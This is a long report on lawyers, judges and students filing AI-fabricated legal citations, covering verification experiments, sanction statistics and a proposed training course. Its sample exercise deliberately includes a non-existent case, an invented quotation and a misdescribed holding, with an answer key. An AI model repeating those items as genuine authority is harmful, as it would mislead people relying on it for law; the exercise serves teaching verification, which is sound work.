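The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses at the university in which students wrote essays with the help of chatbots and had to check every reference the chatbots suggested. A library lecture first explained hallucinated references and showed how to confirm details in chemistry databases. Students presented their drafts in class and submitted them for instructors' comments before writing the final version.

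The chatbots produced 456 references, and 47% of them had at least one fabricated element, most often the year, issue or volume. References to famous journals such as *Nature* were more likely to be right than references to the specialist journals that chemists mostly use, just as chatbots are more likely to be right about famous court cases than obscure ones. Only 58% of the references that students could confirm as genuine were relevant to the essay. Many students spent more than an hour checking the references, and some said this had put them off using AI for later assignments.

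Even so, 49% of the final reports still contained fabricated references. The library treats this as a failure to follow through, and it is a poor result for a course mainly about checking references, but it doesn't mean that students ignored the instructions. If each report had only three references, each with a 47% chance of being faulty, about 85% of the reports would contain a faulty one without any checking. With ten references, nearly all of them would. This comparison may overstate the effect of checking, because real errors cluster and the library may not have counted a wrong volume number in the final reports as it did in the chatbots' lists. But roughly half the students seem to have removed every fabricated reference, which probably took real work.

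The library recommends checkpoints that let instructors see and assess students' verification. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, which used eye tracking to study how students check sources, similarly suggests that students keep a short log of important claims, the source they checked for each, and how it changed their answer. Students can still fake a log, but it is harder to write down what the court decided on page 983 of *United States v. Washington* without opening the opinion.

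### Warnings and deadlines

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers gave students a much simpler lesson, a warning about the particular task ahead. The researchers told them that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks under a time limit.

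Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked ChatGPT's mathematics answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that students had not exactly ignored the message, but that "competing pressures" and their trust in AI for certain tasks had overridden it.

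The result on summaries is encouraging for law because comparing a summary with its source is a support check. It is also one of the few results in which a warning changed what people did, whereas Spearing and colleagues found mainly that warnings made people trust AI less. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), an experiment with 208 Korean adults, found that a warning about hallucination made people accept less AI-generated misinformation. That result is useful too, but it doesn't show that people checked the claims, since they can reject a claim without checking it.

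People who verify more often also do not necessarily verify well, a distinction that TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* takes from the review by Blanchard and colleagues. The Boston result concerns only whether students checked, so a student who skimmed an article's abstract and approved a wrong summary would still count as having checked.

Lawyers make the same complaint about time as the students. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the effect of a deadline. Their experiments use puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

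In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a confident explanation. People opened the assistant on a little over half the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and they were more confident in their answers overall. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer without thinking it through.

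In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. With the assistant available, they solved 38.9% of the puzzles, compared with 51.9% for people with unlimited time. But they were no more inclined to follow wrong advice. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. This suggests that a deadline is more an excuse for following wrong advice than a cause of it. Lawyers have a stronger case for blaming deadlines, because checking twenty holdings takes an afternoon, while checking a puzzle takes a moment's thought.

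### Feedback and cash

The third Wharton experiment is the most useful to teachers. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and randomly split them into two groups. One group learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right, and earned 20 cents plus a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. The other group got neither feedback nor a bonus.

Among people who had consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% without feedback and cash to 42.3% with them. The share who accepted its right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%. If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, the signal detection measure d′ rises from about 0.3 to about 1.2, while the cut-off for rejecting an answer hardly moves. People had become better at telling good advice from bad, an improvement that the *Bad News* game struggled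 to produce.

Even with feedback and cash, people still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they saw. Shaw and Nave gave the same people both, so the experiment can't show whether feedback alone would have been enough. Scientific American writes that both practices reduced deference to faulty AI, which could suggest that they were tested separately. Some of the improvement also came from people trying harder in general. On the one puzzle where nobody had the assistant, the group with feedback and cash scored 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the other group.

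Conditions in the experiment were also unusually good for learning. The assistant was wrong about half the time, and corrections came within seconds, so a participant could see after two or three puzzles that it was unreliable. A legal research tool is right much more often, and nobody tells its user about the errors. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that users often never learn the truth and so have no reason to doubt the tool.

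Higher stakes alone would probably not be enough. Scientific American also describes an experiment in which people classified images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. The simulation showed them innocent civilians, including children, and the devastation left by a drone strike. A robot then gave a random opinion. People's first judgements were mostly right, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with. This should also worry anyone who relies on students to make their own judgement before running a checker, because these people had done so.

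Another finding is relevant to Steven Schwartz's decision to cite *Varghese* after his search had found nothing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions with or without the option of asking an AI. When they could ask, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". Paying them for correct answers made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people who had no AI to ask. For a lawyer, saying "I don't know" about a case means leaving it out of the brief. If a chatbot makes that harder, it is even more important for exercises to accept "not yet established" as a verdict.

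### Phishing training, the largest test at work

None of these experiments taught practising lawyers or judges. Alimardani's law students come closest, but lawyers might do better or worse than they did. Lawyers have databases, a professional duty to check and careers at risk, but they are also busier and more confident than students, and no teacher marks their briefs. Most of the studies ended soon after the teaching, so they can't show whether participants were still checking a month later.

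For a large test on people at work, we have to look at training against phishing, e-mails that imitate a trusted sender to get someone to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Grant Ho and colleagues tested this practice in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to groups that saw one of several kinds of lesson after clicking, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

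Trained employees clicked on fake messages 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, which is one fewer click for every 59 messages. Employees who had recently taken the yearly security course that many organisations require did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The method's design resembles what the education research recommends, since people saw realistic fakes, made real mistakes and got an explanation right away. But three-quarters of the employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later fake, though people who finish a lesson they could have closed are probably more careful to start with.

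The hospital results are strong evidence against relying on brief lessons that staff can click away, or on an annual course with no test afterwards. Compulsory ethics hours for lawyers often resemble that annual course. The results are weak evidence against a two-hour session in which people check citations and see how they did, because hardly anyone at the hospital did anything similar.

People have to judge an e-mail largely on sight, as with the headlines in the news experiments, while a lawyer can look up every case. Phishing is a closer comparison for misrepresented authority, because a lawyer who won't read every passage has to pick out the doubtful ones. The hospital's 1.7-point difference is a reasonable warning of how little a short lesson may improve that skill.

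The penalties also differ. An employee who clicked on a simulated message lost a minute at most, while a lawyer who files a fake citation may pay thousands of dollars and lose a client. That risk might make lawyers more attentive, although the lawyers who kept filing fake citations after *Mata* made headlines faced it too.

Ho and colleagues also found that the choice of bait affected clicks far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. That difference is about seventeen times the effect of the training. A teacher who tests a class on one set of fakes before a course and a different set afterwards could easily record a large improvement or decline that comes entirely from the choice of fakes. The students in Chicago answered different questions before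 and after their lesson. Teachers can avoid this problem by having half the class see the second set first, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with participants when they retested *Bad News*.

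## What the record of sanctions says about learning from example

Since June 2023, American judges have in effect run an uncontrolled test of teaching by example on practising lawyers. They publish opinions that explain how lawyers came to file invented cases and how they were penalized, and newspapers repeat the stories. Two years later, in a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called his own hope that *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" naive.

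### The case that the example failed

Decisions like *Mata* have become more common despite the publicity around that case. Vaquill counted the American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, or about 17 a month in 2025 and 39 a month in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, on 18 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit took a similar total of 239 from the same database. Vaquill's yearly figures add up to 225 by the end of 2025.

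Separate counts also rose. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. In Britain, Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to end the problem. His list reached 100 entries in October 2026.

In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026), who teaches at Brooklyn Law School, makes the fullest argument that punishment has failed. He examines Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers signed papers in civil cases before federal trial courts. Lawyers who sign a paper certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their claims. A judge may punish a breach, but only as much as needed to deter those lawyers and others like them from repeating it.

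Rodriguez draws on deterrence theory, which holds that a penalty discourages people if it is certain, severe and quick. Punishment is uncertain in these cases because judges disagree about when they may impose it. Usually the judge raises the problem rather than the opponent. When that happens, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires proof of bad faith, while most other circuits ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. In *United States v. Cohen*, a New York lawyer cited three fake cases that his client had passed to him, because he believed another lawyer had found them. The judge saw "extreme carelessness" but no bad faith, so he could not sanction the lawyer.

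Some judges only warn. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that responded to errors by a creditor's lawyer by reminding the lawyer to take care, over the dissent of a judge who wanted sanctions. A lawyer learning from published cases could therefore conclude that the penalty depends largely on the judge.

Individual fines in Rodriguez's sample range from $250 to $7,500. A rule known as the safe harbor slows sanctions. An opponent who wants them must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing, and there is no penalty if it is withdrawn. Rodriguez would end this protection for hallucinated law, apply the test of reasonableness everywhere, and let judges award the opponent's legal costs without a separate motion.

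He infers from the growing number of cases that sanctions have not deterred lawyers. He also quotes a federal judge in Indiana who wrote in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Pfefferkorn notes that the problem persists despite courses for practising lawyers, judges' standing orders on AI and formal ethics opinions.

### Why a rising count proves so little

We can't tell whether the example of *Mata* failed, because we don't know what lawyers would have filed without it. Almost every American lawyer could have read about the case, so there is no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time.

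Lawyers began using AI much more. Rodriguez himself cites a survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work in 2025. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of summer associates, the law students hired for the summer, used it in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges also learned to look for fakes. Charlotin started collecting decisions only in April 2025, so his list includes older ones only if somebody went back and found them.

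Wider use of AI alone cannot explain a rise from 14 decisions to 207 in one year. Even if only 10% of lawyers had used AI in 2024, growth to 54% would be roughly a fivefold increase, while the number of decisions rose about fifteenfold. Heavier use by each lawyer, better detection and better collection of decisions could account for the rest, but so could more carelessness. The invented figures below show how the count could rise while lawyers improve.

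| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 50,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with a fabricated authority | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with a fabricated authority | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 1.4% | 5% | 8% |
| Decisions in the database | 14 | 200 | 400 |

The number of decisions grows almost thirtyfold while the error rate falls by three quarters. But the last row could be the same even if lawyers were getting worse. If there were only 125,000 AI-assisted filings in the third year and 4% contained a fabrication, there would still be 5,000 bad filings and 400 decisions.

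Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* tries to calculate a rate. Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. The rate is tiny partly because most of those 40 million cases probably never involved a brief written with AI, and many never involved a brief at all. It also leaves out every fake that nobody noticed. A more useful rate would be based on the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows.

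The count does rule out the strongest version of Willison's hope. Whatever the rate, hundreds of American lawyers a year still file invented or misdescribed law, despite one of the country's most widely reported legal embarrassments.

### Whether the count is still rising

An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to mid-December 2025 described that year's growth as an explosion. In spring 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the total had reached "a plateau of around 350, 400 decisions a quarter". But the quarterly figures he gave Robert in November fell from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, with 117 so far for the fourth. At least part of this apparent decline comes from the way the list grows.

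A decision enters the database when somebody finds it, which can be months after the judge wrote it. If Charlotin's spring remark described the first quarter, the count for that quarter has since grown from at most 400 to 462. His page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and Robert's total in November was 2,334, so Charlotin had added 879 cases. By the quarterly figures, only about 700 decisions could date from those six months, so roughly 175 of the additions must have been older.

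The third-quarter count was about as recent in late November as the first-quarter count had been in late May. If it grows in the same proportion, it will rise from 376 to between about 430 and 500, and most or all of the decline will disappear. The fourth-quarter count of 117 is too recent to be meaningful.

The safest reading for now is that the number of decisions has plateaued, which is still a change from 2025. If lawyers keep using AI more while that number holds steady, the rate of fabricated authorities per filing is probably falling. Alternatively, judges may have tired of writing about them.

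Falling rates would not show that lawyers had learned from other lawyers' mistakes, since better AI tools could also explain them. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Better tools would produce that shift, but so would lawyers learning from *Mata* to check that each case exists but not what it says. The second explanation would mean that the example worked, but only for the kind of fabrication it contained.

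### Lawyers who had already been caught

Reading about a stranger's mistake is a weaker lesson than having a judge point out one's own. If a judge's correction also fails, the case against learning from example looks much stronger.

In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that a precedent in one of his filings was made up. According to Scientific American, he promised it would not happen again, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". At least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing after a warning.

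Corrections often contain new fakes. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opening brief cited six non-existent cases. The lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fakes, then admitted "a serious error" in the reply brief while adding still more, bringing the total to 23. In June 2026, Masnick reported on Techdirt that judges had caught lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, citing fake cases, and that their corrected brief contained more. The lawyer before Rodriguez's Indiana judge had filed invented citations on three separate occasions.

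In most of these examples the lawyer had received a correction but not yet a penalty, so they test feedback more than punishment. Feedback improved people's judgement in the Wharton experiment and probably in the Chicago classroom. The lawyers most likely differed in what they did after the correction. A person who has just learned that six citations are false, and has a few days to fix them, may well ask the same tool for replacements, because the correction identified the bad cases without giving a method for finding good ones.

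Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. The judge said he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Ending a case is one of the most severe sanctions in civil court, and it affects the client as well. But the lawyer's evasions concerned the bill, so they don't show whether he checked his next brief.

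On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the city pointed out the fakes about two weeks after she filed her brief in 2025. When she was told to produce the cases, she sent the federal court 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At the hearing she first offered three other cases that had different courts, different years or slightly different names, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

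The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025 and ordered her to give copies of his order to her client, the bar association and a state court. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid nothing and had not sent the state court its copy. She had also neglected other clients, one couple so badly that they won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so her suspension is poor evidence about AI training. Her failure to follow the order does show that a sanction meant to inform others works only if someone makes sure the lawyer complies.

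The larger problem is that all these people are in the record because they failed again. The record doesn't show which lawyers changed their habits after a warning. To judge from repeat offenders whether sanctions work, we would need to know how many sanctioned lawyers reoffend and how many would have reoffended without a sanction.

Sanctioned lawyers could offend at a much higher rate than other lawyers even if penalties work. Suppose that one sanctioned lawyer in fifty files another fake authority within a year. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and at 2026's pace courts write about 470 decisions a year involving a lawyer who filed one, or roughly one for every 2,800 lawyers. Sanctioned lawyers would then be offending at more than fifty times the ordinary rate. But forty-nine of the fifty would not have offended again, and all fifty had already filed a fake once, so they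 were not typical lawyers.

### Fines and sanctions that teach

If fines deter carelessness, they do so by making it expensive. Among the American decisions involving lawyers that record a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median of $3,000. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours and cost $2,000 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in fifty led to the median payment, skipping the check would cost $60 on average. The payment would have to reach $100,000 for that average to match the cost of checking. The largest in Vaquill's count, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204, mostly the other side's legal fees.

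The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and a possible suspension, which matter more to most lawyers than $3,000. A more serious objection is that it assumes lawyers know they are taking a risk, and many of these lawyers didn't. The lawyer in *Cohen* thought a respected colleague had found the cases. The one in *Farris* trusted a legal publisher's product. Raising the fine has little effect on people who believe their citations are real. They need to know where the tool fails and to have a habit of checking citations even when they don't suspect a problem.

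The official notes to Rule 11's 1993 amendments list seminars and other educational programmes among the sanctions judges can impose, and in 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered training on AI and legal ethics. But Rodriguez found that money penalties are by far the most common response.

Other orders turn the lawyer's mistake into a lesson for people around him. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, in March 2026, a federal judge in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees and to file the sanctions opinion in every case in which he appears for the next twelve months. As a lesson for the lawyer, the repeated filing is mostly humiliation, but his opponents and judges learn from it whose citations to check first, which makes detection more certain.

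In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years.

No court has published results for any of these measures, so a ranking has to rest on research elsewhere. A compulsory course on its own is probably the weakest of the three, because it resembles the yearly security training that made no difference at the Californian hospital. The *Lnu* requirement looks more promising because it recurs with every filing, long after people forget a course. A judge could also order the firm to publish the checking procedure it adopts afterwards, which almost no sanctions opinion does, so that other firms could copy it.

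One fairly consistent lesson from the published orders is to admit the error at once. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. In Colorado in 2023, a lawyer who noticed before a hearing that he had cited fake cases said nothing, then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

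The same consideration complicates Rodriguez's plan to abolish the safe harbor. Without it, opponents could report a fake to the judge immediately and recover their costs, which would make punishment quicker and more certain. But the safe harbor also gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a bad brief, which rewards them for admitting the error early. Without that reward, some might argue that the case exists but is hard to find, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. A compromise would keep the chance to withdraw but require the lawyer to tell the court why, so that the error is still on record.

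### Rules that require verification

Sanctions come after the damage is done, and some courts have turned to rules that apply before filing. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's May 2026 rule amendment covers checking both that a cited authority exists and that it supports the point it is cited for. California and Texas have discussed similar requirements. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt it.

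Adding a sentence for lawyers to sign at the foot of the page may not help, because they already have a duty to check what they file. A signature under Rule 11 certifies a reasonable inquiry, yet lawyers have signed hundreds of briefs that cite invented cases. They could sign the new sentence without reading it, too.

However, a specific statement may work where a general one doesn't. A requirement to verify that a case exists and is accurately cited names an action, which "reasonable inquiry" does not, and the lawyer sees it while there is still time to check. Such a rule would most help people who know how to check but don't get round to it. It would do little for a self-represented tenant who has never opened a case-law database, unless the form also explained how to look up a case.

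Rodriguez asks the committee that drafts the federal civil rules for similar guidance. Under it, lawyers who use AI should confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, review the AI's argument for logic and merit, and not delegate this work to an assistant or another program. The last condition would have barred the lawyer in *Noland* from running his brief through more software instead of reading it.

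### What data would separate deterrence from education

Sanctions that only frighten lawyers might lead them to use AI less, or to check citations more carefully for a while after a heavy penalty in their own district. If lawyers are learning from the sanctions, they should get better at catching difficult errors, such as a real case cited for the opposite of what it held, and stay better whether or not a local judge has recently fined anybody.

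To see either, researchers would have to draw a random sample of briefs instead of counting decisions. A checker could screen the briefs first, and people could confirm what it flags. The sample would include fakes that opponents and judges missed, which no list of sanctions contains. Distinguishing a rate of 1% of briefs from a rate of 0.5% with reasonable confidence would take about 4,700 briefs from each period.

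Even a falling rate in such a sample could come from better software. The missing figure is how often AI drafts contain a fabrication before a lawyer touches them, which researchers could estimate by giving the tools of each period the same drafting tasks, much as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT. If a share *r* of drafts and a share *f* of the filed briefs made from them contain a fabrication, the share of bad drafts that lawyers put right is

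1 − *f* ÷ *r*

Suppose 20% of drafts and 2% of filed briefs contain fabricated authorities in one year, and two years later the figures are 5% of drafts and 0.5% of filed briefs. The rate in filed briefs has fallen by three-quarters, but lawyers caught 90% of the bad drafts in both years, so they have not become better at detecting fabrications. If the later rate in filed briefs were 1% instead, it would still have halved, but the lawyers' catch rate would have dropped to 80%. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to what happened between 2023 and 2026.

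Researchers could test Florida's rule without a new experiment by comparing briefs filed there before and after the amendment with briefs from states that changed nothing over the same months. The rule reminds lawyers of a duty but teaches them no new skill. If invented cases declined in Florida relative to other states but misdescribed cases did not, lawyers would be looking up case names and citation numbers without reading the opinions.

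## Building and testing a course for lawyers, judges and the public

Nobody appears to have tested how a complete course on fabricated authorities affects people's real work, but evidence from negotiation classes, browser games and chatbot experiments supports the separate parts. These fit into one class of two and a half hours and two follow-ups. The version below is for about 20 practising lawyers who can use a case-law database.

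| Step | Time | What people do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | 45 minutes | Check six citations and write a verdict on each, without knowing how many are false | People who have just accepted a fake can't easily say that only careless people do |
| Feedback | 25 minutes | Watch the teacher open the source that settles each item | People seldom learn from an error that nobody corrects |
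| Two cases | 30 minutes | Read short accounts of *Mata* and *Farris* in pairs and write down the fault they share | Comparing cases helps people see past the details |
| Supervised checking | 50 minutes | Check a document of their own while the teacher walks round | The teacher can see who stops as soon as the name matches |
| Delayed test | 90 minutes, six weeks later | Check a new eight-citation brief without any checking software | Scores on the day overstate what people remember |
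| Audit | Within six months, on a date nobody knows | Nothing, because a colleague checks a sample of what they have filed | Only real work shows whether people check when nobody has asked them to |

A full check takes roughly ten minutes per citation, so checking six takes an hour. The blind test is deliberately shorter than that, so people have to decide which sources to open, as they do at work.

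About half the citations in the blind test are false, but the eight-citation brief should look like normal work, so some copies contain one false citation, some two and some none. Because the two tests contain different proportions of false citations, a teacher can't measure progress by subtracting one score from the other. The teacher can instead give the same brief to the next class before its course starts and compare the two classes' scores. A reliable comparison requires results from several classes.

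People should agree to the audit when they enrol, without learning the date. The auditor takes two filed documents per person, searches for every quotation, and reads the source passages for a few of the other citations. Even if all 40 documents from 20 people are clean, the true rate of bad documents could be as high as 7%. If the audit or the supervised session reveals a false citation in a document already before a court, the lawyer should report it to the judge at once. The course organiser should explain this on the first day and have a template letter ready.

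### A sample exercise

The sheet below would be the blind test. It opens with a warning that some of the authorities may be false and that nobody should copy them elsewhere. For each item, people write "sound", "wrong" with the reason, or "not yet established" with the next place they would look.

1. A state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, 397 U.S. 254, 264 (1970).
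2. The same rule protects people who receive Social Security disability benefits. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, 424 U.S. 319 (1976).
3. A judge must read the whole transcript before denying a new trial. *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004).
4. Federal district courts have "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" arising under the bankruptcy code. 28 U.S.C. § 1334(b).
5. "A hearing after dismissal cannot cure the want of one before it." *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill*, 470 U.S. 532, 546 (1985).
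6. Trial judges should review proposed orders with care, because a lawyer may have used AI to write them. *Payne v. State*, No. S26A0459 (Ga. May 5, 2026).

| Item | Answer | What settles it | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Reading page 264 | The person now doubts everything |
| 2 | Real case, opposite result: the Court required no full hearing beforehand | Finding out who won | The person stopped at the subject |
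| 3 | No such case: 268 Ga. App. [INVENTED] 362 | Searching by citation, then by name, then in a second database | The person accepted one of the real cases called *Bryant v. State* |
| 4 | Real statute with one wrong word ("of", not "over") | Reading the section | Anyone who calls it fabricated has mistaken a slip for an invention |
| 5 | Real case, invented quotation | Searching the opinion for "cure the want" | The person relied on the sentence sounding right |
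| 6 | Sound | Finding the docket number on the court's website | The person gave up because the citation has no volume or page |

Two of the errors come from real court papers. *Bryant* appeared in a Georgia prosecutor's brief and then in a judge's order. The wrong word in the statute comes from a brief written before ChatGPT, where Liu and colleagues found it with their automated checker. The errors in items 2 and 5 are new but follow the pattern in *Farris*.

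Participants get a point for a verdict only if they write down what they opened. On items 3 and 6, they get half a point for "not yet established" if they name a sensible next step. For the class as a whole, the teacher reports how many of the three false items participants caught and how often they called one of the other three fabricated.

Most of the 25 minutes of feedback should go to items 2 and 5. Item 2 is harder because a lawyer who opens *Mathews* will find pages about hearings and disability benefits, and has to read on to learn that the claimant lost.

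### Lawyers: checking at the moment of signing

Lawyers who learn in class how to check authorities still have to remember to do it. Psychologists call one technique for this an implementation intention, which means deciding in advance to do a particular thing when a particular event happens. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of the technique in 2006 and found that it helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. For a lawyer, the natural event is signing the brief, because every brief needs a signature and it comes after the last edit.

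New York's court advisory committee on AI also relies on the signature. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the committee rejected both banning AI and requiring disclosure of its use. It preferred to treat signing a filing as certification that it contains nothing fictitious. The lawyers who filed fakes had all made a similar promise, so a course has to teach people what to do to keep it.

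In the last ten minutes of the supervised session, each lawyer can draw up a signing sheet with one row per authority. Each row lists the page the lawyer opened, the words found there, who won the case, and the initials of the person who looked. The sheet serves the same purpose as a student's log of checked sources, but the lawyer has to complete it before signing.

Some judges already order something similar. In *Parker v. Labat*, one of the January 2026 entries in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to take six hours of training. The lawyer must also attach a sworn statement to every later filing in that court that he or she personally checked all its citations and quotations.

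The sheet should have a section for the other side's authorities. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a Minneapolis case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the non-existent cases his opponent had cited. The judge did not sanction him but wrote that lawyers have an obligation to do a basic check of the citations in each other's arguments. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope, but he thinks judges may refuse them relief, as happened in *Noland*.

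The course also has to use the tools that people have at work. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence, representing clients who can't pay a lawyer. One, a private lawyer in Washington State, could not afford Westlaw and used only Fastcase, the database that Steven Schwartz's firm had. Another complained that many courses on AI dwell on its pitfalls and teach no usable practices. Seventeen people are too few to represent the profession, but the Washington lawyer could not repeat at work the checks taught in a class that uses only Westlaw.

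### Judges and their staff

Judges need the course because briefs from either side may contain fabrications, and because they or their staff may put fabrications into their own decisions. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reported on a judge who discovered that the lawyers on both sides had used AI to argue. In that situation, the judge can't count on either side to expose the other.

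Cheong and colleagues report that one tracker listed 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, 16 of them by judges. Judges probably account for so few partly because they write fewer documents than lawyers do, and partly because only an appeal is likely to expose a judge's mistake.

*Payne v. State* shows how a fabrication can pass from a lawyer to a judge. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to write a brief opposing the request, then drafted the order denying it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the judge signed the draft unchanged and that Payne's lawyer had not noticed the false citations either.

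In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), Georgia's Supreme Court found that nine citations in the trial judge's order were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. On 5 May 2026, the court cancelled the order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyer had drafted. It suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and AI. Payne did better than Torres, whose appeal over the dog failed because his own lawyer had drafted the order in his case, but she still had no decision on her appeal.

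In Québec, the decision-maker was an arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties. A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the provincial health authority, and in August 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in its contract. When the provider's lawyers looked up the three judgments the arbitrator had cited, each citation led to a completely different case, according to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*.

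The Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026, the first publicly reported annulment of its kind according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court reasoned that the parties were entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen, so he could not delegate his reasoning to anyone or anything else. For the same reason, the court held decision-makers who use AI to a stricter duty than lawyers. The result depended on how central the false sources were, and an isolated false citation would not necessarily have led to annulment.

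The most serious American example began in July 2025, when a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited sworn declarations from four people who may not exist.

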